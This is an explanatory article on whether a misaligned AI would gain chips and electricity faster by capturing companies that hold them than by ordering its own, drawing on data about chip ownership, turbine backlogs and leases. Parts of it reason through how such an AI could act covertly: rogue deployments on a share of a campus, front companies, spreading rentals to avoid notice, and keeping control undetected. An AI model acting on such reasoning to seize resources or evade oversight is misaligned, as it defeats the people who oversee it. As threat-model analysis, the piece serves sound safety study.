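# Would a misaligned AI gain computing power and electricity faster by taking over companies that already hold them than by buying its own?

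## What is the argument?

Artificial intelligence systems run on specialized chips in large data centers. An AI trying to run more copies of itself, or to train a successor, would need more of those chips and the electricity to power them. If the AI were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept, how it got the hardware would be a safety problem. It could order equipment or take over companies that already have it. The argument for expecting a takeover is that the equipment is in short supply. Makers of chips, gas turbines and transformers have sold their output years ahead, a few large companies hold much of what exists, and a new buyer has to wait behind earlier customers.

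The argument assumes that a misaligned AI exists and wants computing power and electricity. It concludes only that the AI would get them faster by taking over companies that already have them than by buying its own. The argument has no single author. Writers on AI risk were already debating in 2022 whether an AI would take what it needs or trade for it, and the argument combines that question with what energy and chip analysts report about shortages.

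### What a data center needs

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers. Most AI work runs on graphics processors, or GPUs, which sit in racks a little over two meters tall. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat into the air. Each GPU also needs fast memory right beside it, and manufacturers join the two in a delicate step called advanced packaging. Transformers lower the grid's high-voltage electricity to a level the equipment can use. A site can also generate power by burning natural gas in its own turbines.

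Builders measure data centers in gigawatts. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) equates one gigawatt, a billion watts, with the entire output of a typical nuclear plant. That can power 750,000 American homes (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). A gigawatt is a rate, as Cook points out in *How much is a gigawatt?*. The corresponding unit of energy is the gigawatt-year, one gigawatt drawn for a year. A one-gigawatt site that opens two years earlier yields two extra gigawatt-years, which is an easy way to measure the benefit of speed. Some published figures count only the power used by the computers, while others count the whole site, including cooling. The two differ by only about 14 percent in Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data center.

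### Why money alone does not produce it at once

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. The largest technology companies can pay that, but they still have to wait, because each component comes from a different industry with its own queue of customers. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), lists six bottlenecks with delays measured in years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging. A new chip plant takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In July 2026, the turbine maker GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine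 backlog climbs to 116 GW*.

Each part is also useless on its own. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) cites Yury Dvorkin, who led a Johns Hopkins University study of grid equipment, as saying that a finished data center without transformers has no power. Capacity therefore means working computing hardware together with the electricity to run it.

Buyers can get some equipment sooner by paying more. Dvorkin told Trapnell that well-funded data center developers pay a premium to get transformers sooner, and that utilities have to outbid them. But the premium probably climbs steeply as buyers try to go faster. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the extra cost of fast expansion rises with the fourth power of the pace for computing equipment and with the square for ordinary capital. Doubling the pace would therefore multiply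 the extra cost by sixteen for computing equipment and by four for ordinary capital. The fourth power is the modelers' own judgment, with a range from 3 to 5, so it is an illustration rather than a measurement. A newcomer would also be bidding against rivals with strong reasons to pay for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, and that its owner should be willing to pay at least double the usual power price to open a year sooner.

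### What the holders have

A holder is a company that already has running capacity, queue positions or both. A queue position is a right to future capacity that others must wait for. It may be an equipment order with a delivery date, a power contract, a grid connection or a chip allocation (the share of scarce chip output that a supplier assigns to a customer). It may also be a slot reservation, a paid agreement that holds a place in a manufacturer's production schedule before the customer signs a firm order. The biggest holders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data center operations, such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that these five own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power.

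Companies often use computing power that other companies own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, under contracts that cover reserved chips, networking and storage but not the purchase of buildings, as Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains. A company that rents this way also counts as a holder, because it can already use running machines that an outsider can't.

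What a holder has can take three forms, and the argument is much stronger for some than for others.

Running capacity is installed, powered and at work. Whoever gains control of it can use it the same day.

Capacity under construction is harder to value. Epoch AI tracks when each data center campus starts construction, when it first operates, and when its power reaches one gigawatt. Most of the value arrives late, because computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost of a current data center, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and the chips are typically installed near the end. Someone who seized a campus six months before opening might find walls, cooling and a substation, but no chips. Headline totals can obscure how much capacity is usable now. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports 93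 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, but projected capacity can't run software until it is built and equipped.

A queue position provides nothing until its delivery date, but it can still be very valuable. The Information reported that Google and Meta both had valuable power rights in New Albany, Ohio, in early 2023, and that Meta later expanded its AI data centers there to make better use of them. For an AI that has taken control in secret, though, waiting for delivery is a danger that it would avoid by taking over capacity already running. Suppose a company's turbines are due in two years and a new order would take five. Taking over the company saves three years, but only if the AI keeps control for the two years until delivery. If the detection rate, the chance that someone finds and stops the attempt in a given period, is 5 percent a month, the chance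 of keeping control for 24 months is 0.95 to the 24th power, or about 29 percent.

### The premises

Capture means gaining the use of a holder's capacity or queue positions, secretly or openly, without the informed consent of those entitled to decide. The argument has five premises.

1. Capacity is scarce and will remain so for years.
2. A few holders have much of it.
3. A newcomer who orders equipment now waits years for it.
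4. Control of a holder gives the use of what the holder has.
5. A misaligned AI could gain that control before a purchase would deliver.

Therefore a misaligned AI would obtain capacity sooner by capturing a holder than by ordering its own.

The conclusion depends mainly on the last three premises. Newcomers have to wait because supply is scarce, and the amount an AI would gain by taking over one company depends on how concentrated ownership is. If ten thousand small firms owned the world's AI chips, taking over a firm might still be quicker than ordering chips, but each takeover would yield very little.

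Shorter delivery times, unsold chips or falling rental prices would count against the scarcity premise, but the evidence so far supports it for the near term. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last at least through the end of 2027. It also doubts that on-site gas plants are a faster alternative to grid connections at scale, because turbines are also scarce and a reliable plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the load it serves. However, the IEA says the pace of building depends on investor sentiment. A collapse in AI spending could put chips and places in the grid-connection queue back on the market within months.

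The concentration of chip ownership would matter less if ownership spread to more companies, or if the owners turned out to have little practical control over how customers use the chips they rent.

The claim that newcomers have to wait is open to more direct challenge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project takes about 24 months from approval to first running chips. That estimate assumes a major operator in a favorable state and excludes the time needed to get major permits and settle a source of power, so an unknown buyer should expect a longer wait. Yet Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days, after being told it would take two years. The xAI case shows that a determined and well-connected buyer can shorten the wait.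 Several cases of unknown buyers getting hundreds of megawatts within months would refute the claim.

The argument assumes that an AI that controls a company can use the company's computing power and electricity. This assumption could fail, because suppliers might cancel orders, contracts might forbid a transfer, and staff might walk out or cut the power. If there were evidence that any of these would happen quickly after a takeover, the assumption would hold only for secret takeovers, in which suppliers and staff carry on as before because they have noticed nothing.

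The timing premise is the hardest to test because no AI is known to have taken over a company that holds these resources. The premise would be false if gaining control of a large company took longer than the roughly two years a construction project takes, or if defenders stopped nearly every attempt before the AI gained anything from it.

### Four routes

The conclusion compares capture with ordering, but an AI seeking capacity would have other options. It could lease or buy from a holder that agrees to the deal and gets paid. A lease signed under a false name still counts, because the owner decides what to hand over and collects the rent. The AI could also build up capacity outside any holder by renting, buying or stealing it piece by piece, which is independent accumulation. Small cloud rentals count as independent accumulation even when a hyperscaler owns the machines, because no holder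 hands over a large block.

A hypothetical AI with $50 billion and no equipment could buy about 1.1 gigawatts of new capacity at $44 billion per gigawatt. For roughly the first two years, it would have nothing to run on, and much of its money would sit idle because the chips are the largest expense and arrive last. After that, it would own a site that would work for years.

Leasing could be far quicker. Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but in the first quarter it grew at an 80-fold yearly rate, which left it badly short of computing power. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) says organizations "cannot simply buy their way to growth" while hardware is physically scarce. Anthropic rented instead. In May 2026 it agreed with SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, to use all of Colossus 1, more than 300 megawatts, within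 the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Epoch AI lists the site's cost as $12.9 billion and its computing power as 276,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses different AI chips as a number of Nvidia H100 processors.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt facility with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, renting a gigawatt would cost about $2 billion a month, and the AI's $50 billion would last about 25 months. Unless the AI earned more in the meantime, its money would run out around the time an ordered site would have opened.

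None of the five premises rules out leasing. To show that capture is the fastest route, the argument also needs the claim that holders have no spare capacity or would refuse to lease it to a misaligned AI. The Colossus deal shows that a large block of capacity can be leased quickly, but the tenant was a famous company with fast-growing revenue, and the landlord's own AI lab had a second supercomputer to use. An AI would need people or a front company to sign the lease, and getting a gigawatt would take three vacancies of that size.

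An AI that accumulates computing power independently can avoid relying on one large provider, but it then has to manage many rental accounts. If it kept spending on each account below $1 million a month to avoid attention, renting 300 megawatts at the same rate would take about 600 accounts. Each would need a name and a means of payment, and each might prompt a query from the provider.

In a capture, the AI hardly needs the $50 billion, except perhaps to pay bribes or buy shares. How much it gains depends on how openly it acts. A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. If one used 5 percent of a one-gigawatt campus, it would have 50 megawatts, a sixth of what Anthropic rented. An AI that seized the campus openly would have the full gigawatt until someone cut the power. In both cases the machines are already running, so the delay is the time it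 takes to gain control of them.

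## Who holds the capacity, and how long would a new buyer wait?

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, to about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Other owners were still buying, and their 29 percent came to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what they had at the start of 2024.

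There is no public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns them from sales. It starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other chip sellers report, then assigns the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports of large purchases. To compare different chips, it divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs most of the calculations many times with different plausible values and reports the median.

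The estimate leaves out chips smuggled into China, so the hyperscalers' true share may be slightly lower. A bigger problem for the argument about capture is that Epoch AI counts a chip when its maker books the sale, which can be months before the chip runs. If the usual lag is one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if it is two quarters. On those assumptions, 20 to 40 percent of the stock was in transit or awaiting installation, and an AI that took over the owner could not have used those chips immediately.

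Epoch AI also defines ownership loosely. For instance, outside investors will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center, and some companies have pledged their data centers as collateral for loans. Such investors and lenders might have a say in what happens to the machines.

Among the five hyperscalers, Google alone owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 7 million for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. OpenAI's data centers drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 920,000 per gigawatt. Colossus 1, the site Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has almost exactly the same ratio. At that ratio, Google's chips would need about 5.5 gigawatts and those of all five hyperscalers about 15.

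### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so counting chips by user gives a different picture from counting them by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
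|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

Together the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the running stock if chips take one quarter to install, and about half if they take two. Epoch AI judges that the share was probably under half. The rest likely went to smaller AI developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and other kinds of AI, such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

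The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are wide because their parent companies don't disclose how they divide their chips. Google says about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's own models. Meta has no cloud business, but about half of its AI computing power went to recommender systems, according to outside estimates from mid-2025.

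Because one company can own a chip while another rents it, an AI could reach a chip in an Amazon data center by taking control of either Amazon or Anthropic, which rents it. The AI therefore has more possible targets than the companies counted in the ownership figures. A hyperscaler also has much less idle hardware than its total capacity, because paying customers use a large part of it and would notice if they lost it.

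### What the holders have on order

The world's stock of computing power triples every year, so the share provided by chips already installed falls quickly. Epoch AI expects growth in 2026 to be similar to 2025's. If so, two thirds of the world's computing power at the end of 2026 will have been added that year. An AI that took over a company's running chips but lost the company's allocation of new chips would hold a shrinking share of the total.

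The largest buyers of computing power plan to use much more of it. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and it forecast internally that its data centers would reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the figure Epoch AI uses as an example, OpenAI would add about 10 gigawatts in two years. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, and Amazon aimed to bring one gigawatt into operation that year. The hourly price of renting a GPU has risen about 30 percent in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause.

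The five hyperscalers have made even larger commitments. By late October 2026, they had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by Bloomberg's count, as The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That would pay for 68 gigawatts of servers at Epoch AI's price of $44 billion per gigawatt, but the real figure must be much lower because the total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Still, a newcomer with $50 billion would be bidding with less than 2 percent of what these five have committed.

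A newcomer would need about 920,000 H100-equivalents to use a gigawatt at OpenAI's ratio, or roughly 7 percent of all the computing power that chip sellers delivered in 2025. A supplier would have to take that many from other customers or from its future growth. But chip supply is easier to speed up than the supply of power equipment, because chip output is growing fast and installation is quick. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to get delivered hardware working in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

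### The line for gas turbines

Data centers that generate their own electricity compete with utilities for gas turbines. The three major makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, all have more orders than they can fill soon.

GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas turbines under contract at the end of June 2026, up from 83 at the end of 2025, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Firm orders made up 53 gigawatts, and slot reservations made up the other 63. GE Vernova (2026) reported 122 gigawatts under contract at the end of September and expected at least 130 by the end of the year. During the second quarter, the company signed 20 gigawatts of new agreements and shipped 3.

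Jaffe (2026) reports in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* that Siemens Energy had 69 gigawatts of gas turbines on order at the end of June. The company expects to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts this year. At that rate, the backlog would take about four and a half years to clear, yet Siemens Energy tells customers to expect a wait of about three. Rising output would explain much of the gap. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that the company shipped 6 gigawatts in one quarter, a rate that would clear the backlog in just under three years. One quarter is weak evidence of a lasting rate, though, and Penrod gives the wait as three years or more.

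Mitsubishi's backlog is smaller in gigawatts, but its buyers wait at least as long. Jaffe puts the backlog at 32 gigawatts in one place and, for large-frame turbines, at 35 in another. Javier Cavada, who heads Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in June that new installations now take five years or more, compared with two years just after the pandemic. The company was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Cavada put worldwide demand at over 100 gigawatts a year, compared with an average of 30 in the decade before the pandemic.

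These lines might grow longer. Siemens Energy executives said in November that high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). GE Vernova has also discussed agreements that would lock in customers' purchases for about five years in the first half of the 2030s, but it had signed none by April 2026.

### When would a new order arrive?

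GE Vernova publishes enough about its plans to estimate a delivery date. It aimed to reach 20 gigawatts a year in the third quarter of 2026, and plans 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. The calculation below assumes 20 gigawatts in 2027, 27 in 2029 (halfway between the 2028 and 2030 targets) and 30 in 2031. It also assumes that GE Vernova fills contracts in the order it signed them and that every slot reservation becomes a firm order.

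| Period | Output (GW) | Left to deliver from 116 GW under contract in June 2026 | Left to deliver from 130 GW under contract in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2026 | 10 | 106 | – |
| 2027 | 20 | 86 | 110 |
| 2028 | 24 | 62 | 86 |
| 2029 | 27 | 35 | 59 |
| 2030 | 30 | 5 | 29 |
| 2031 | 30 | 0 after 2 months | 0 after nearly 12 months |

A customer who ordered from GE Vernova at the end of June 2026 would have 116 gigawatts ahead of it. GE Vernova would deliver all but 5 of those gigawatts by the end of 2030 and reach the new order around the beginning of March 2031. With the 122 gigawatts reported for September, that date moves to the middle of July 2031, and if the total reaches 130 gigawatts at the end of 2026, it moves to December 2031. A buyer who waited six months to order would therefore get its turbine about nine months later.

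In April 2026, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that about 10 gigawatts of production remained unsold across 2029 and 2030 combined (AlphaStreet, *GE Vernova Inc Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company then had 100 gigawatts under contract and was planning for 24 gigawatts a year. With those inputs, the same method gives 5 gigawatts unsold, which differs from Strazik's figure by less than three months of production.

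The 2031 date depends on the factories expanding as planned. GE Vernova's second-quarter shipments ran at only 12 gigawatts a year, far below even 20. If output rose to 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and stayed there, a buyer behind 130 gigawatts of orders would wait until the summer of 2032. If output never went above 20, the buyer would wait until the middle of 2033. The 30-gigawatt target looks the least certain. Jaffe cites Moses Sutton, an analyst at BNP Paribas, as saying that expansion to that level will depend on firm future orders.

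Cancellations would shorten the wait. If customers gave up a quarter of the 63 gigawatts they had reserved in June, the queue would shrink by about 16 gigawatts, or roughly six months of production at the 2031 rate. Some customers also choose a later slot than the earliest available. Strazik said many buyers early in 2026 wanted turbines in 2030 rather than 2029 because their construction would not be ready sooner. A newcomer could sometimes take the earlier slot they passed over, but by July GE Vernova was offering reservations for 2031.

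### How much of the line belongs to AI companies?

Most of GE Vernova's turbine customers are not AI companies. In April 2026, only about 20 of its 100 contracted gigawatts were explicitly for data centers, according to AlphaStreet's transcript. The rest were for what the company calls traditional customers. Nearly 90 customers in 24 countries were in the queue.

This weakens the argument for taking over a company to get turbines. If the five hyperscalers held all 20 gigawatts in equal shares, an AI that took over one of them would gain 4 gigawatts of turbines, or 4 percent of the line. Allowing for the spare generating capacity that the IEA says a reliable on-site plant needs, those turbines could power a data center load of about 2.4 to 3.1 gigawatts. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. But the AI would still be far from controlling the turbine supply, and some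 of its turbines would not arrive for years.

Hyperscalers accounted for about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations in October 2025, according to Particle News' short news summary *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook as orders jump*. That can be consistent with data centers' smaller share of the whole line, because reservations are only part of the line. If hyperscalers still held a third of the 56 gigawatts reserved in April 2026, they would have about 19 gigawatts, almost the whole data center share. In that case, AI companies' turbine places would be mostly slot reservations, and the firm orders would belong mostly to others.

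The 20 percent also leaves out data centers that buy electricity from a utility. If a utility orders a turbine to supply a new Amazon site, GE Vernova may well count it as a sale to a traditional customer. An AI that took over Amazon would then gain a contract for the power, but the utility would keep the turbine and decide how to use it in an emergency. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, says that data centers and the United States have taken so much capacity in recent quarters that many other buyers have put off their decisions.

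Data centers appear to be a stronger presence in the market for electrical equipment, such as transformers and switchgear (devices that connect, disconnect and protect circuits). GE Vernova's data center orders for this equipment passed $5 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The company earns roughly $300 million per gigawatt of data center capacity it serves, so those orders would equip about 17 gigawatts. The true number is probably lower, since GE Vernova is trying to sell more equipment per site.

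### The slowest part sets the date

A buyer can order its chips, transformers and everything else on the same day, so its delay depends on the longest wait. The table lists the main waits for a buyer starting at the end of 2026.

| Part of the project | Evidence | Approximate wait | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova turbine | At least 130 GW expected under contract by the end of 2026 | 5 years | Calculation from GE Vernova and Turbomachinery Magazine |
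| Mitsubishi turbine | Contracts for delivery in 2031–34 (June 2026) | 5 years or more | S&P Global |
| Siemens Energy turbine | 69 GW on order (June 2026) | 3 years or more | Penrod |
| Complete gas power project | Construction, permits and fuel supply (April 2026) | 3 years | AlphaStreet |
| Data center construction | From approval to first running chips, for a major operator | 2 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
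| Transformers from Prolec GE | $5 billion of orders (April 2026) | 1.5 years | Calculation from AlphaStreet |
| High-bandwidth memory | Shortage through at least the end of 2027 | At least 1 year until supply eases | IEA |
| Large grid connection | Among the bottlenecks measured in years | Years, depending on the site | Kauf |
| Advanced chip packaging | Among the bottlenecks measured in years | Years for new production; less with an existing allocation | Kauf |
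| Chip installation | After delivery | Weeks to 3 months | Epoch AI |

The transformer figure comes from one manufacturer, Prolec GE, which GE Vernova bought outright in February 2026. GE Vernova expected Prolec to earn about $3 billion in revenue over the rest of the year. At that pace, Prolec's $5 billion of orders would take about 18 months to fill. The wait for the largest transformers is probably longer, because Prolec's average includes smaller units. Supply is growing, but slowly. Siemens Energy, another transformer maker, plans to expand its capacity by half by 2030.

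If a newcomer ordered everything for a one-gigawatt site on January 1, 2027, and planned to power it with new GE Vernova turbines, the transformers would arrive in mid-2028. The building could be ready at the end of that year, and the turbines would come at the end of 2031. These waits overlap, so the site could open around the beginning of 2032, once workers had installed the turbines. Paying extra to get the transformers in 2027 would not make the site open sooner, because it would still have to wait for the turbines.

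If the newcomer bought from Siemens Energy and got its turbines in three years, it could open around the beginning of 2030. The turbines would then no longer be the only obstacle, because the site might not be ready when they arrived. Strazik told analysts in April that turbines are often "really not the gating item", because building the plant, getting permits and arranging a gas supply take about three years anyway.

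The same reasoning limits what an AI could gain by capturing a single queue position. Suppose it took over a company with a GE Vernova slot in 2028 but no site, permits or gas supply. It would receive the turbine three years earlier than a newcomer, but preparing the rest of the project would take until the end of 2029, so it would gain only two years. To gain more, it would have to capture a company that had already secured all the slow parts of a project at one site. Hyperscalers are better targets than most because they plan whole campuses.

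A place in line for a power connection can also become more valuable while its owner waits. OpenAI's data centers held about 515,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2023 and about 920,000 two years later, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. If that continued, a connection promised for 2028 would support much more computing than one of the same size does today.

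### Can a newcomer get around the line?

Two small companies, Luma, which makes AI video tools, and Poolside, which develops AI for writing software, have each announced a 2-gigawatt project. That is slightly more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. At Epoch AI's price, the servers for one such project would cost about $88 billion. If companies this small could get 2 gigawatts quickly, buying capacity would be much more competitive with taking over companies that already hold it.

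But an announcement shows only that a company has a plan and, usually, partners willing to be named. The company and its partners may not have ordered the turbines or secured the chips, and developers can announce a project's final size when they have money and power for only a first phase. These projects would count against the argument if hundreds of megawatts were running well before a new buyer's turn in line came up. Until then, they show that newcomers can join the line, but not how long they will wait.

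Buyers have also looked for power equipment outside the usual order books, including used gas turbines from plants that have closed or no longer need them. A used turbine has no factory wait, but the buyer still has to move and overhaul it, obtain permits and connect a gas supply. If those steps take the three years that Strazik describes for a gas project, a used turbine saves up to two years compared with a new one from GE Vernova, and almost nothing compared with one from Siemens Energy. The saving could be considerably larger at a site that already has permits and a pipeline. Supply is limited because each used turbine has to come from an owner willing to part with it.

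Steam turbines are another substitute, but they need boilers, so the buyer must find two large pieces of equipment instead of one. A plant that burns gas under a boiler also uses more fuel for each unit of electricity than a modern gas plant that recovers its waste heat. A developer who values an early opening at hundreds of millions of dollars might accept that cost, but would still have to wait for permits and construction.

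More manufacturers are also entering the market, including the Italian company Ansaldo Energia, which has returned to selling gas turbines in the United States (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Buyers are also ordering aeroderivative turbines, which are smaller and based on jet engines. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of these in the second quarter of 2026, along with 52 heavy-duty turbines. Several small turbines can replace a large one, but a gigawatt would take dozens.

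These alternatives cut the likely wait for a newcomer building a gigawatt with its own gas supply from about five years to about three. A shorter wait requires something already in place, such as a permitted site with a gas pipeline or a working grid connection. A company with one of these is already partway to being a holder, and a newcomer without one would need to buy or lease it from an existing owner.

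## Can a place in the queue change hands?

A newcomer could skip most of the wait by buying or leasing from a company further ahead in line. If outsiders can easily do that, an AI with money has little reason to take over a company. A takeover also gains the AI little if even the owner can't redirect the company's equipment and contracts.

The people who run a company can usually redirect what it has without outside permission. They can move chips between its data centers, or postpone one project and send its turbines to another. Passing a place in the queue to a different company is harder. The contract names a buyer, who under ordinary contract law can't hand over its obligations unless the seller agrees. Leasing avoids this problem, because the owner keeps its contracts with suppliers and the tenant pays to use what they provide.

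### Turbine slots

A slot reservation buys little more than a place in the production schedule. In February 2026 the Canadian electricity producer Maxim Power Corp. (2026) reserved one large GE Vernova turbine, with delivery targeted for 2030 at the latest. Maxim had to pay a nonrefundable deposit, and the two companies agreed only to negotiate a sales contract in good faith. Root's *GE Vernova Is Getting Cash Today for Deliveries in 2030* reports that they will settle the price later and that such reservations are GE Vernova's normal practice. Siemens Energy customers typically pay 10 to 15 percent of a turbine's price to hold a slot for about six months, according to SupplyChainBrain's *AI Boom Has European Buyers Paying Extra to Secure Gas Turbines*.

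These fees are small compared with what an early slot is worth. Power Magazine reports that Atlas Energy Solutions, an energy company, agreed to pay Caterpillar $840 million for about 1.4 gigawatts of generating equipment, or about $600 million per gigawatt. If large turbines cost about the same, holding slots for a gigawatt would cost $60 million to $90 million. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a gigawatt of data centers one year sooner is worth more than $5 billion to the owner. A holder who could freely resell a slot would therefore make a large profit.

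Manufacturers have good reason to keep that profit. If Maxim no longer wanted its turbine, GE Vernova could keep the deposit and offer the slot to another customer at the current price. It would gain nothing by letting Maxim choose the next buyer. The written agreements also specify the buyer and the equipment. Maritime Electric's *Slot Reservation Agreement* with the supplier ProEnergy, which the Canadian utility filed with its regulator, names one buyer, one seller and two turbines of a single model.

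Some reservations will probably lapse. The energy commentator Nieboer treats them as options and expects many to be dropped when speculative data center projects fail. A lapsed slot goes back to the manufacturer, so an outsider might get it by being next in line or by outbidding the customers ahead of it.

Firm orders are easier to resell, because the owner has a contract for an actual machine. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, reports that a secondary market in turbines is starting to emerge as failed projects leave their owners with turbines they can't use. In a separate report, it describes availability on this market as surging. If customers resold just 5 percent of GE Vernova's 53 gigawatts of firm orders, more than 2.6 gigawatts would come up for sale, enough to matter to a newcomer. The buyer would still need a site, permits and fuel.

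An AI that secretly controlled a company with a place in the queue would not need the manufacturer to approve a new buyer, because the name on the contract would stay the same. But it would have to keep up the payments and, for a slot reservation, complete the negotiations. It would also have to pick the right company. Power Magazine describes a $2.4 billion contract under which the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox will supply 1.2 gigawatts of boilers and steam turbines to Base Electron, which also has an option on a further 1.2 gigawatts. The electricity is for data centers owned by another company, Applied Digital. An AI in control of Applied Digital would have a claim on the power but no control over the equipment order or the option.

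### Grid connections and power contracts

A grid connection is tied to a particular substation, so its owner can't move it to another city as it could a turbine, but the owner can change what the electricity is used for. A hyperscaler can replace ordinary servers in a building with AI chips on the same connection, and Meta similarly used power rights it already had to expand in New Albany. An AI in control of the company could order the same change, though it would need chips and a plausible reason for displacing the existing work.

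An outsider can get the electricity by renting a building that already has a power connection. Data center developers have recently signed tenants at $1.5 million to $2 million per megawatt per year, according to the Miami Herald. That presumably covers the building and its power connection but no computing hardware, since renting AI chips costs far more. At those rates, a gigawatt of ready buildings would cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year, which a newcomer with $50 billion could easily afford. But it would have difficulty finding a gigawatt of vacant space and the chips to fill it.

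Older power contracts may also be worth less to a new controller than they appear. Keel Infra, an infrastructure company, says regulators and grid operators are changing the terms for very large users in Pennsylvania, in Texas and across PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, to favor those who bring new generating capacity. Others can still get service, but they may face power cuts at busy times, extra costs or lower priority. If an AI captured a company for its 500-megawatt connection, the utility might therefore be able to reduce the supply when the grid was under strain.

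### Buying the whole company

Since a connection stays with its site, the surest way to get one is to buy the site or the company that owns it. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced on December 22, 2025 that it would buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data center sites. It completed the purchase on March 10, 2026 for $4.75 billion in cash plus Intersect's debts, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet Completes $4.75 Billion Acquisition of Intersect Power* (2026). The purchase took 78 days from announcement to completion, compared with a five-year wait for a turbine.

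In those 78 days, Google got a multi-gigawatt set of planned energy and data center projects, including a combined power and data center site in Haskell County, Texas, according to Converge Digest. It got no running AI chips, and the projects still have to be built. The purchase also excluded the part of Intersect that sells power through the grid, which the shareholders moved into a new company, IPX Power, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Google completes US$4.75 billion Intersect Power acquisition*. Google had an advantage over an outside buyer because it already owned a minority stake in Intersect and many of the projects were for its own use.

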